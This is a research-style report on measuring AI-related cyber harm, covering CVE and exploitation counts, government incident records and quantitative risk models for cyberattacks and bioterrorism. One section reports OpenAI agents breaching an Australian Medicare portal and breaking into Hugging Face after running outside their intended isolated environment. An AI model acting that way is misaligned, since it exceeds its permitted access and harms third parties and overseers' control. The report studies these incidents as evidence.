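Recorded cyberattacks appear to have increased in late 2026, a few months after AI models first completed whole attacks on simulated networks. The size of the increase varies widely between records, and none of them isolates how much of it AI caused. Even so, cyberattacks are among the better-documented harms. Bengio and colleagues find many known cases of scams, blackmail and fake intimate images made with AI, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

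### Published and exploited software flaws

Authorised organisations give newly published software flaws a number in a public register called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, which sells data on such flaws, had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November. A second count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025.

Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of these flaws, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Even if that share stayed the same, an increase from 50,000 to 100,000 published flaws would double the number exploited, from 700 to 1,400.

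Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that the share was higher in 2025, when VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 884 flaws.

| | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published flaws | 48,150 | 100,222 | 2.1 |
| Newly exploited flaws | 884 | 1,363 | 1.5 |
| Exploited as a share of published | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0.74 |

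With seven weeks of the year left, the number of exploited flaws had grown by about half, while the share of flaws that were exploited had fallen by a quarter.

Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks flaws and their exploitation, advises against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number published. More organisations may now register flaws, which raises the published total without changing the danger. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) also reports that GitHub and VulnCheck have added missing older records to their catalogues. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so 1.4 percent is not the chance that a newly published flaw will be exploited.

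The count of exploited flaws depends on who compiles it. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) links much of the increase since 2024 to security firms that began registering flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a program for running websites. The US government's list showed no increase by July, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026), but that list is much less complete. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy machines, of which the government had listed only 12. An entry on either list means only that somebody exploited the flaw, whether against one website or thousands.

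Comparisons between years are fairer when every flaw is given the same amount of time after publication. Garrity found that attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. So by June, the surge in published flaws had not produced a matching surge in early attacks.

The pace of exploitation may have increased in the autumn. Zero Day Clock, which combines several lists, recorded 674 newly exploited flaws in the first eight months of the year, or 84 a month. VulnCheck's total of 1,363 by mid-November implies about 280 a month from September. Attackers may have become much more active, but VulnCheck may also have added a batch of older cases.

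AI probably explains much of the growth in published flaws. Josh Bressers, who coordinates the disclosure of flaws at VulnCheck, attributes most of it to AI-assisted searches. But Garrity could link only 1,061 flaws to AI by name, about 3 percent of those published in the first half of the year. Attackers had exploited 14 of these, or 1.3 percent, close to the overall rate. Flaws found with AI therefore seem no more dangerous than others.

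Many of these discoveries make people safer. Google itself found 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one July update to its Chrome browser. A chart of published flaws counts these the same as flaws that attackers found first.

### The gap between reports and repairs

Finding a software flaw reduces risk only after someone fixes it and users install the fix. Since April 2026, Anthropic and its partners have used the company's models to search important software for flaws through Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for open-source software. These are the figures for 2 November.

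| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) counts another 4,866 flaws that maintainers know about but have not fixed. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), the count of 217 covers entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while a higher count includes every repair that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. Maintainers have therefore repaired 4 or 12 percent of the reported flaws, depending on the definition.

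The gap between possible flaws found and flaws fixed is growing. Between 8 September and 2 November, the models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. People have to check each finding, and Anthropic says this step limits the pace. It now sends many reports without an outside check, so maintainers have to do the checking. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 such reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

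Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 over the same eight weeks. In many of these cases, somebody else had probably found the flaw independently, and attackers with similar tools could do the same before a repair is ready. Even when a repair is ready, it may be installed too late. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that organisations are taking longer to install repairs for flaws that attackers already use.

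These figures leave out defensive work on private software. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Almost none of that work would appear in a public register, so the open-source backlog is a poor guide to whether AI has helped defenders overall.

### Attacks recorded by governments

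Records of attacks come closer to measuring harm than records of flaws do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes yearly counts. The counts below come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) for the first two years and from ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) for the third.

| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents needing the centre's support | Nationally significant incidents |
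|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | not given | not given | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The number of nationally significant incidents fell by 61 percent in the latest year, assuming the centre classified them in the same way as the year before. Reports rose by 6 percent, though better detection could explain some of the increase. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* (2026), enrolment in the centre's service that warns organisations about attacks rose by 52 percent.

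In November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) says the attackers combined software designed to test network defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attacks broke into some systems and shut down some services. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, but were faster, cheaper and more persistent.

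Many of these attacks would not appear in counts of exploited flaws. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says the tools often try weak passwords or misuse connections intended for software developers. Such weaknesses have no entry in the CVE register, so harm could rise considerably while the count stayed the same.

Japan's figures show a much larger change. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate was more than 7.7 times as high. AI may have played a part in many of these breaches, but the count is not limited to breaches involving AI. One attack on a shared supplier could also lead many of its customers to file reports.

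### AI's share of the Binance theft

Even a detailed investigation of one attack may not show how much AI contributed. The Record reported that hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 and that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, held fake job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that this tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

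AI's contribution depends on how likely the theft would have been without it. Suppose hijacking the tool raised the attackers' chance of success from 50 to 60 percent. Then, on average, a sixth of the loss, about $1 billion, is attributable to the tool. If it raised the chance from 5 to 60 percent, the attributable loss is about $5.8 billion. Investigators can establish that the attackers used the tool, but they cannot observe what would have happened without it.

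On Segal's account, the theft is also weak evidence about more capable attackers. A company had given an AI tool access that attackers could take over, so the harm depended on how widely and carelessly organisations use AI. The same applies to some ordinary intrusions. Garrity lists 28 flaws in AI products that attackers began to exploit in the first half of 2026. In one case, attackers stole login details by exploiting flaws in a program for building AI agents. Records that label all such cases "AI-related" combine harm that attackers cause by using AI with harm they cause by exploiting organisations' AI tools.

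### OpenAI's published agent incidents

Records of models that misbehave without a human attacker are even harder to interpret. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Some known incidents were serious. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and Information Age reports that the government learned of it only in September. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI had meant to keep them in an isolated test environment. Business Standard reports that the breach took hours and would probably have taken a person weeks.

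These nineteen cases show that such failures happen outside staged tests, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of times the agents ran. The rate would be about one in 53,000 if they ran a million times, and about one in 530 million if they ran ten billion times. Even if the list were complete and the number of runs were known, chance alone would leave the expected number of cases uncertain, with a 95 percent range of about 11 to 30.

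The list is unlikely to be complete. If OpenAI had noticed and published only a tenth of the cases, the true number would be 190. The listed cases are concentrated in May and June, perhaps because agents behaved worse in those months, because OpenAI ran more agents, or because it searched those months more thoroughly. Because cases take time to discover, the most recent months look safer than they were.

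### Why the records do not yield a response curve

The records only loosely constrain the link between capability and harm. Even if growth in the cyber time horizon, which AISI estimates at 5.9-fold a year, caused every change in recorded harm, the elasticity of harm to the time horizon would depend almost entirely on the choice of record.

| Record | Change | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Nationally significant UK incidents, year to August | 61% fall | −0.5 |
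| Exploited flaws on the US government's list, to July | no increase | 0 |
| Exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list, 2026 at the pace so far | 78% rise on 2025 | 0.3 |
| Breach reports in Japan, over about six months | nearly eightfold rise | 2.3 |

An elasticity of 0.3 would mean strongly diminishing returns from capability to harm, while 2.3 would mean that harm grows much faster than capability. The assumption behind the table is also wrong, because the number of exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list had already grown by 15 percent in 2025. If that growth would have continued without AI, the estimate of 0.3 falls to 0.24. No country or industry went without AI in 2026, so nobody can directly observe what would have happened otherwise.

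The delay between a gain in capability and the resulting harm matters most when capability jumps. If capability grew at a steady exponential rate and harm followed six months later, the delay would not change the estimated elasticity, because both would still grow at constant rates. But hacking ability jumped in April 2026, and according to the NCSC, attacks with AI agents began to rise in September, after cheap open models had become much better. A study that ended in August would have missed most of any effect.

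Wider use of AI can also be mistaken for an effect of greater capability. Suppose attacks rise eightfold while capability doubles, which implies an elasticity of 3. If the number of attackers using AI also quadrupled, attacks per user only doubled, and the elasticity is 1. The relevant figure depends on why more attackers started using AI. If better models attracted them, the larger figure describes the full effect of capability. If they started only because someone released an easier program for using existing models, the smaller figure is a better estimate of the next model's effect.

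Defenders' use of AI can completely hide the effect of attackers' use of it. If attackers make twice as many attempts but better defences halve the success rate, the number of successful attacks stays the same. That would be good news about current harm, but people would be more exposed than before if the defences stopped keeping up.

The worst events may not appear in a few years of records. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 5 percent, the chance of three years without one is 86 percent. If AI doubles the yearly chance, the chance of three quiet years is still 73 percent, so they are only weak evidence against a doubling. Totals for ordinary losses are also unstable. NCSC New Zealand's *Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025* recorded a 75 percent fall in direct financial losses in a single quarter. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice for governments an evidence dilemma,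 because acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### What an informative dataset would contain

A useful dataset would cover all attempted attacks, including those that failed. For each attempt, it would record the date, the method, how far the attacker got, the damage, the model involved and the amount of inference compute used. Developers of closed models have some of this information in their usage logs. Nobody has complete logs for open-weight models, because people can run them on their own machines. To track misbehavior by agents, companies would need to publish how many times they ran the agents, what kinds of access the agents had and what share of the runs they monitored.

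The method for detecting attacks should stay constant. A fixed group of organisations could report every intrusion under the same rules each year, and researchers could add decoy machines to attract attacks. Decoys alone are not enough. According to Zero Day Clock, the internet-facing decoys it uses have detected attacks on 45 percent of the known exploited flaws in network devices but only 2 percent of those in operating systems.

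Researchers also need comparison groups. They could compare attacks that AI agents can automate, such as guessing passwords, with attacks that still depend mostly on people, such as bribing an employee. If the first kind tripled while the second rose by half, and reporting improved equally for both, AI-related causes would account for roughly a doubling of the first kind.

An experiment could measure the benefit to defenders. Reviewers cannot check all of the models' findings at once, so Anthropic could randomly choose which of several equally severe flaws they check first. Researchers would then compare how many of the flaws checked first and how many of those checked later were exploited before a repair was available. Both groups would have to be large. If attackers normally exploit 1.4 percent of flaws, halving that rate would reduce the expected number of exploited flaws from 14 to 7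 in groups of 1,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In groups of 10,000, a fall from 140 to 70 would be clear.

Records of near misses would be the most useful for disasters too rare for counts to show a trend. If intruders in power or water networks got further each year before defenders stopped them, researchers could see the danger growing before any attack succeeded.

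## Expert judgement and quantitative risk models

Records of past harm cannot show how much damage the next AI model will do, so some researchers estimate it by modelling particular attacks. They split each attack into parts, use data where they can, and ask experts how much AI would change each part. In most of these estimates, AI raises expected harm. In the cyberattack models, however, the uncertainty about total harm is much larger than the estimated effect of better AI.

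### SaferAI's six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method of the research organisation SaferAI. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.
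3. Estimate these factors for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, of how much a model could help.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if a model reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range for yearly harm.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies these steps to nine scenarios: phishing by amateurs, data theft with purchased passwords, the sale of stolen access to company networks, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small companies, ransomware against large ones, sabotage of a regional power utility, sabotage of a much larger one, and espionage by a leading state. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

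In the scenario for small companies, SaferAI assumes that ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year without AI. An attempt succeeds 6.4 percent of the time and costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. Yearly harm is then

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million.

Even these starting values are uncertain. Attackers rarely reveal their failures, and victims often keep attacks secret. The security company Sophos reports an average ransom about four times as high as the average reported by another firm, Coveware.

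The next step is to link the factors to benchmark scores. SaferAI ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and asked experts to imagine a model that could solve a particular task and every easier one. Real models can fail easier tasks and solve harder ones. The best model SaferAI found on BountyBench had solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105 and those of the 15 easiest to 120, so SaferAI treated the model as able to solve the first 14 tasks and nothing harder. The risk estimate is therefore for a hypothetical model that solves 12 easy tasks the real one failed and none of the three hardest it solved.

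SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine accepted. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. With ten factors and five levels of AI capability, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round.

This took so much work that the panel covered only ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

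### Estimates at current and saturated scores

SaferAI compared a world without AI with two levels of AI capability, the best AI available in autumn 2025 and a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. With the 2025 AI, expected harm was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and amateur phishing had the largest relative increase. According to the simulated experts, AI already helped with writing personal emails and researching victims. With the hypothetical model, expected harm was higher still.

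For espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimates fell below the baseline at the 2025 level. The simulated experts' responses suggested that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the fall is a statistical artefact. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI calculates the average from the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b* as (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. Suppose the baseline has values of 5, 10 and 75, which gives an average of 20. If a simulated expert only lowers the highest value to 15, the average falls to 10, which halves estimated harm without any judgement that AI makes attackers less effective.

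The table gives the simulated experts' estimates for ransomware against small companies. The first five rows show the most likely value of each quantity.

| | Best AI of autumn 2025 | AI that solves all benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group each year | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.70 million | $0.76 million |
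| Total yearly harm | $103 million | $196 million |
| 90% range for total harm | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The most likely total nearly doubles between the two levels, while the top of the range at the first level is about 200 times the bottom. Much of that uncertainty comes from things that AI does not change, such as the number of groups at the start, so the comparison between the columns may be more reliable than either total. The first total is not comparable to the $102 million baseline, although the two figures are almost identical, because the baseline is a product of best guesses and the most likely value of a lopsided distribution can be far below its average.

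These figures may also be too low. For the same scenario, the human panel expected much larger increases in total harm, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

The second column is no longer entirely hypothetical. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as an indicator because leading models could solve about 93 percent of its tasks. Once a model solves every task, the risk estimate cannot rise further, even if later models are more dangerous. SaferAI would need harder tests, and experts would have to re-estimate the factors for each one.

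### Where the experts disagreed

The human experts disagreed most about how many attackers there would be, how often they would attack and how much damage they would do. These disagreements grew as the imagined AI became more capable. The experts agreed more closely about probabilities, although this is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent.

Experts disagreed largely about whether a lack of technical skill is what holds criminals back. Some expected AI to bring in new groups that could reuse old ransomware code. Others pointed out that established ransomware operators demand deposits from their partners, and that victims are less likely to pay criminals without a reputation. AI could also greatly reduce the time needed to find and exploit flaws, but a group that attacked much more often might draw police attention.

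The chance that a victim pays was one of the most disputed probabilities. Several experts doubted that a model's score on programming tasks was any guide to its skill at negotiating a ransom. Most abilities improved together in older models, but heavy training on technical tasks may have weakened that link. The panel's estimates also varied widely for the chance of moving from one computer to others on the same network, because AI might help trick employees well before it could find new technical routes.

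Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should generally have been less certain, but the correlation between distance from the average and the width of the stated range varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

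The simulated experts' probability estimates were on average within 6 percent of the human experts' estimates, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. That agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because all five were versions of the same model and may have shared the same errors.

### How small changes and errors multiply

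Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all succeed. If each has a 50 percent chance, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.1 percent. Raising every step to 60 percent gives 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent, which is 6.2 times as high.

The same arithmetic applies to experts' errors. If each step truly has a 50 percent chance of success and experts estimate 60 percent, their estimate for the whole attack is six times too high, although each answer looks reasonable.

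Experts must also estimate each step's chance of success assuming the earlier steps have worked, as SaferAI asked them to. If half of all companies have weak defences, where each step works 90 percent of the time, and half have strong defences, where each works 10 percent of the time, then any single step works 50 percent of the time on average. Multiplying that average across ten steps gives a 0.1 percent chance of success. But an attack on a randomly chosen company would succeed about 17 percent of the time, because an attacker who gets through the first steps is probably attacking a company with weak defences.

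Uncertainty about the main factors multiplies too. Suppose harm is the product of three factors, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, and each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 3. Assume that the errors are independent and that each factor is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. The variances of the logarithms add up, so the spread of the product's logarithm is √3 times that of a single factor. The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of

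3^√3 ≈ 6.7

in either direction. A central estimate of $100 million would have a range from $15 million to $670 million.

If the errors all go the same way, they multiply to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the range runs from about $4 million to $2.7 billion. This could happen if an expert who overrates AI does so for every factor. SaferAI allows for this by drawing all the factors in each simulated outcome from the same expert.

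Even if researchers knew one of the three factors exactly, the product of all three would still be uncertain by a factor of 3^√2, or about 4.7. SaferAI likewise found that much of the uncertainty about total harm would remain if any single factor were known.

Wide ranges also raise expected harm, because very large losses pull up the average. If the factor of 3 marks each estimate's 90 percent range and the errors are independent, a central estimate of $100 million corresponds to an average of about $195 million. If damage is fat-tailed, the average could be much higher.

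### Thresholds based on expected harm

Developers and regulators could require stronger safeguards when a model's estimated harm passes a set limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers such limits more principled than limits on capability or training compute, which measure danger only indirectly. Other industries already use limits on estimated harm. US aviation rules, for example, allow at most one failure per billion flight-hours that would prevent a safe flight and landing.

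Anterola and colleagues applied the idea to cyberattacks with the equation introduced earlier, which multiplies attempts, success rate and damage. They start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti produced this estimate in a 2026 study. They scaled up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world, and combined the results with global spending on cybersecurity. The estimate leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report a crime.

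Anterola and colleagues then divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. They chose the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage for each kind so that the total matched, and they also set the effect of AI by their own judgement. For ransomware against large organisations, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed and cause $4 million of damage each, or $100 billion in total. A model like Claude Mythos Preview adds 10 percent more attempts. They assume that 60 percent of these succeed, the rate at which Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated corporate attack. The extra harm is

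5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion.

This includes only the new attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of existing attempts from 50 to 60 percent, total harm would rise by $32 billion, from $100 billion to $132 billion.

Over all ten kinds of attack, public access to such a model adds $67.9 billion a year. Almost three quarters of this comes from common crimes such as phishing and fake invoices, and the simulated corporate attack plays no part in that share. If the success rate in that simulation is *p*, the assumptions imply

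extra harm = $49.9 billion + $30 billion × *p*.

A model that never completed the attack would still add $49.9 billion. The relationship is linear because Anterola and colleagues held everything else constant, so their result is not evidence about whether harm grows faster or slower than capability.

The estimate also depends on who can use the model. The table shows the extra yearly harm for three estimates of what cybercrime costs without AI.

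| Access to the model | Baseline $100 billion | Baseline $500 billion | Baseline $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $27 billion | $136 billion | $272 billion |
| Public access through the developer | $14 billion | $68 billion | $136 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $8 billion | $39 billion | $79 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
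| Developer's staff only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these amounts with $1 billion, a figure from California's definition of catastrophic risk. Staying below it would require safeguards that cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release gives them. But the California figure refers to damage from a single incident. The table adds up a year of mostly small crimes, and a million thefts of $1,000 each would total $1 billion even though none of them was a catastrophe.

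The calculation also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI. If better defences prevented 75 percent of the extra harm from common crimes, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. The estimated effects of restricting access are also guesses, since nobody has measured how many criminals would get through a company's checks on its customers.

The success rate for the corporate attack is another weak point. Multiplying the estimates for its separate phases gives 8.4 percent, about a seventh of the 60 percent from the simulation. Anterola and colleagues do not resolve this discrepancy. However, the two figures describe different situations. The phase estimates come from SaferAI's baseline for criminals without AI who attack companies with ordinary defences, while AISI's simulated network had no active defenders. Using 8.4 percent would make the total about $52 billion.

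Because of these uncertainties, Anterola and colleagues base their proposed threshold for cyberattacks on how often a model completes the simulated attack, rather than on the dollar estimate. They would require stronger safeguards once the completion rate is statistically distinguishable from zero with a budget of 100 million tokens.

For automated AI research, they propose a limit on the pace of progress, five times the usual trend for three months, instead of estimating harm. That pace would produce 15 months of ordinary progress in three, a gain of a year. If the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic lasted a full year, it would gain the same amount without reaching the proposed limit.

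### Biological risk without attack data

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence on biological weapons to make a similar calculation. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that there are no useful data on how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people would die. No existing test combines coverage of the whole process, difficulty for current models and validation by several organisations.

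Since AI has helped much more with written problems than with laboratory work, the practical stages may still stop an attacker. But multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage can understate the risk if an attacker has more than one way past an obstacle. Three independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance of success, give a 27 percent chance (1 − 0.9³) that at least one works. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe the expert estimates they would need and leave the threshold undefined.

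Forecasters can still give a probability without attack data. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also made conditional forecasts, estimating the same risk if AI had reached certain capabilities.

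According to the study's abstract, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 percent at baseline and 1.5 percent if AI reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If the annual risk stayed constant for ten years, the cumulative risk would be 3 percent at the lower rate and 14 percent at the higher rate.

The fivefold increase may not be due to AI alone. A world in which AI passes these tests may also have cheaper laboratory equipment or better tools for biological design, and a conditional forecast includes their effects too. To isolate the effect of AI, the forecasters would have to imagine two worlds that differ only in AI capability.

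Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) converts a test result into expected deaths. It considers AI that raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

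The web page for the same report gives a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, with about 10,000 additional deaths and $120 billion in damage. The damage is higher despite fewer deaths because the implied cost per death is $12 million instead of about $8 million. The value placed on a life therefore changes the dollar figure by about as much as the revised probabilities do.

Researchers can check some of the forecasts used in such estimates. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents predicted the results of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices before learning them.

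| Completed all three central tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 7% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 5% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate. Superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most respondents only slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. Such a small change could be reasonable, because models have improved since the trial and novices are not the only possible attackers. But it also suggests that their estimates depended on much more than how well AI helps a novice in the laboratory.

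### Scenarios nobody has considered

Models based on past attacks cannot account for new kinds of attack. If no amateur has ever sabotaged a nuclear facility, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any factor for AI still gives zero. SaferAI acknowledges that its method has difficulty with such cases and cannot cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to identify disasters that no one has yet imagined, before they happen. One team writes detailed scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and what it would cost. The two teams then repeat the process. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta.

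The mathematics comes from insurance. If *N* events happen in a period and event *i* causes a loss of *Z*ᵢ, the total loss is

*X* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*,

where both the number of events and the size of each loss are random. If the two are independent, the expected total is the expected number of events multiplied by the average loss. Three invented scenarios with yearly chances of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 percent and losses of $10 billion, $50 billion and $1 trillion would add $100 million, $250 million and $1 billion a year. The least likely of them makes up almost three quarters of the total, so an analyst who failed to imagine it would miss most of the expected loss.

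Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the two teams independent, so that the people who invent a scenario do not also judge how plausible it is. A detailed scenario can seem more convincing than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely. If a scenario depends on ten details, each with an 80 percent chance given those before it, the whole scenario has about an 11 percent chance of being true. The details still help underwriters see which losses to count and where someone could prevent the disaster.

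This process could find omissions in SaferAI's list of scenarios, but it would not make the probabilities reliable. Underwriters can usually compare their estimates with past claims, but there are no past claims for unprecedented AI disasters. The teams also would not know how many scenarios they had missed.

### False precision

All these estimates look more precise than they are. The $67.9 billion figure, for example, is given to three digits, but its baseline is uncertain by a factor of ten. SaferAI advises against using its exact figures for decisions. Koessler and colleagues add that companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates if permission to release a model depended only on the estimate. They recommend using estimates of harm to help choose capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds.

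Murray and colleagues reply that estimates given in words are harder to correct than numerical ones. Two experts can agree that AI helps ransomware groups "significantly" while one expects 20 percent more harm and the other ten times as much. If they write down an estimate for each factor, they can see whether they disagree about the number of criminals, the chance of success or the damage. The discussions in SaferAI's panel support this reply, since they turned a general disagreement about AI and crime into narrower questions, such as whether a lack of technical skill or a lack of reputation keeps new ransomware groups out.

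Murray and colleagues also argue that events can prove a numerical estimate wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses hardly change, the modelers have to explain why. But this works only for large effects. The $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues estimate is about 14 percent of their baseline, which could itself be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. With a baseline that uncertain, no one could tell whether total losses had risen by that much or not at all.

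Agreement between experts does not replace such a check. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's report and arrived at similar medians, but they could see his figures as they did so. SaferAI warns that its own reviewers may have stayed close to the numbers it showed them.

Estimates of relative risk are somewhat more reliable, because an error in the baseline affects both sides of a comparison equally. In Anterola and colleagues' table, releasing a model for download causes twice as much harm as offering public access through the developer, whatever cybercrime costs without AI. But that ratio is one of their assumptions, so the comparison is only as reliable as the judgement behind it.

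Predictions about intermediate steps are easier to test than predictions about total harm. The laboratory trial revealed a large error in the forecasts within months and without an epidemic. Experts could also predict how often a new model will complete an attack on a network with active defenders, or how many fraudulent applicants will pass a company's customer checks. Researchers could then give more weight to the experts whose predictions were accurate, although skill at predicting test results may not carry over to predicting rare disasters.
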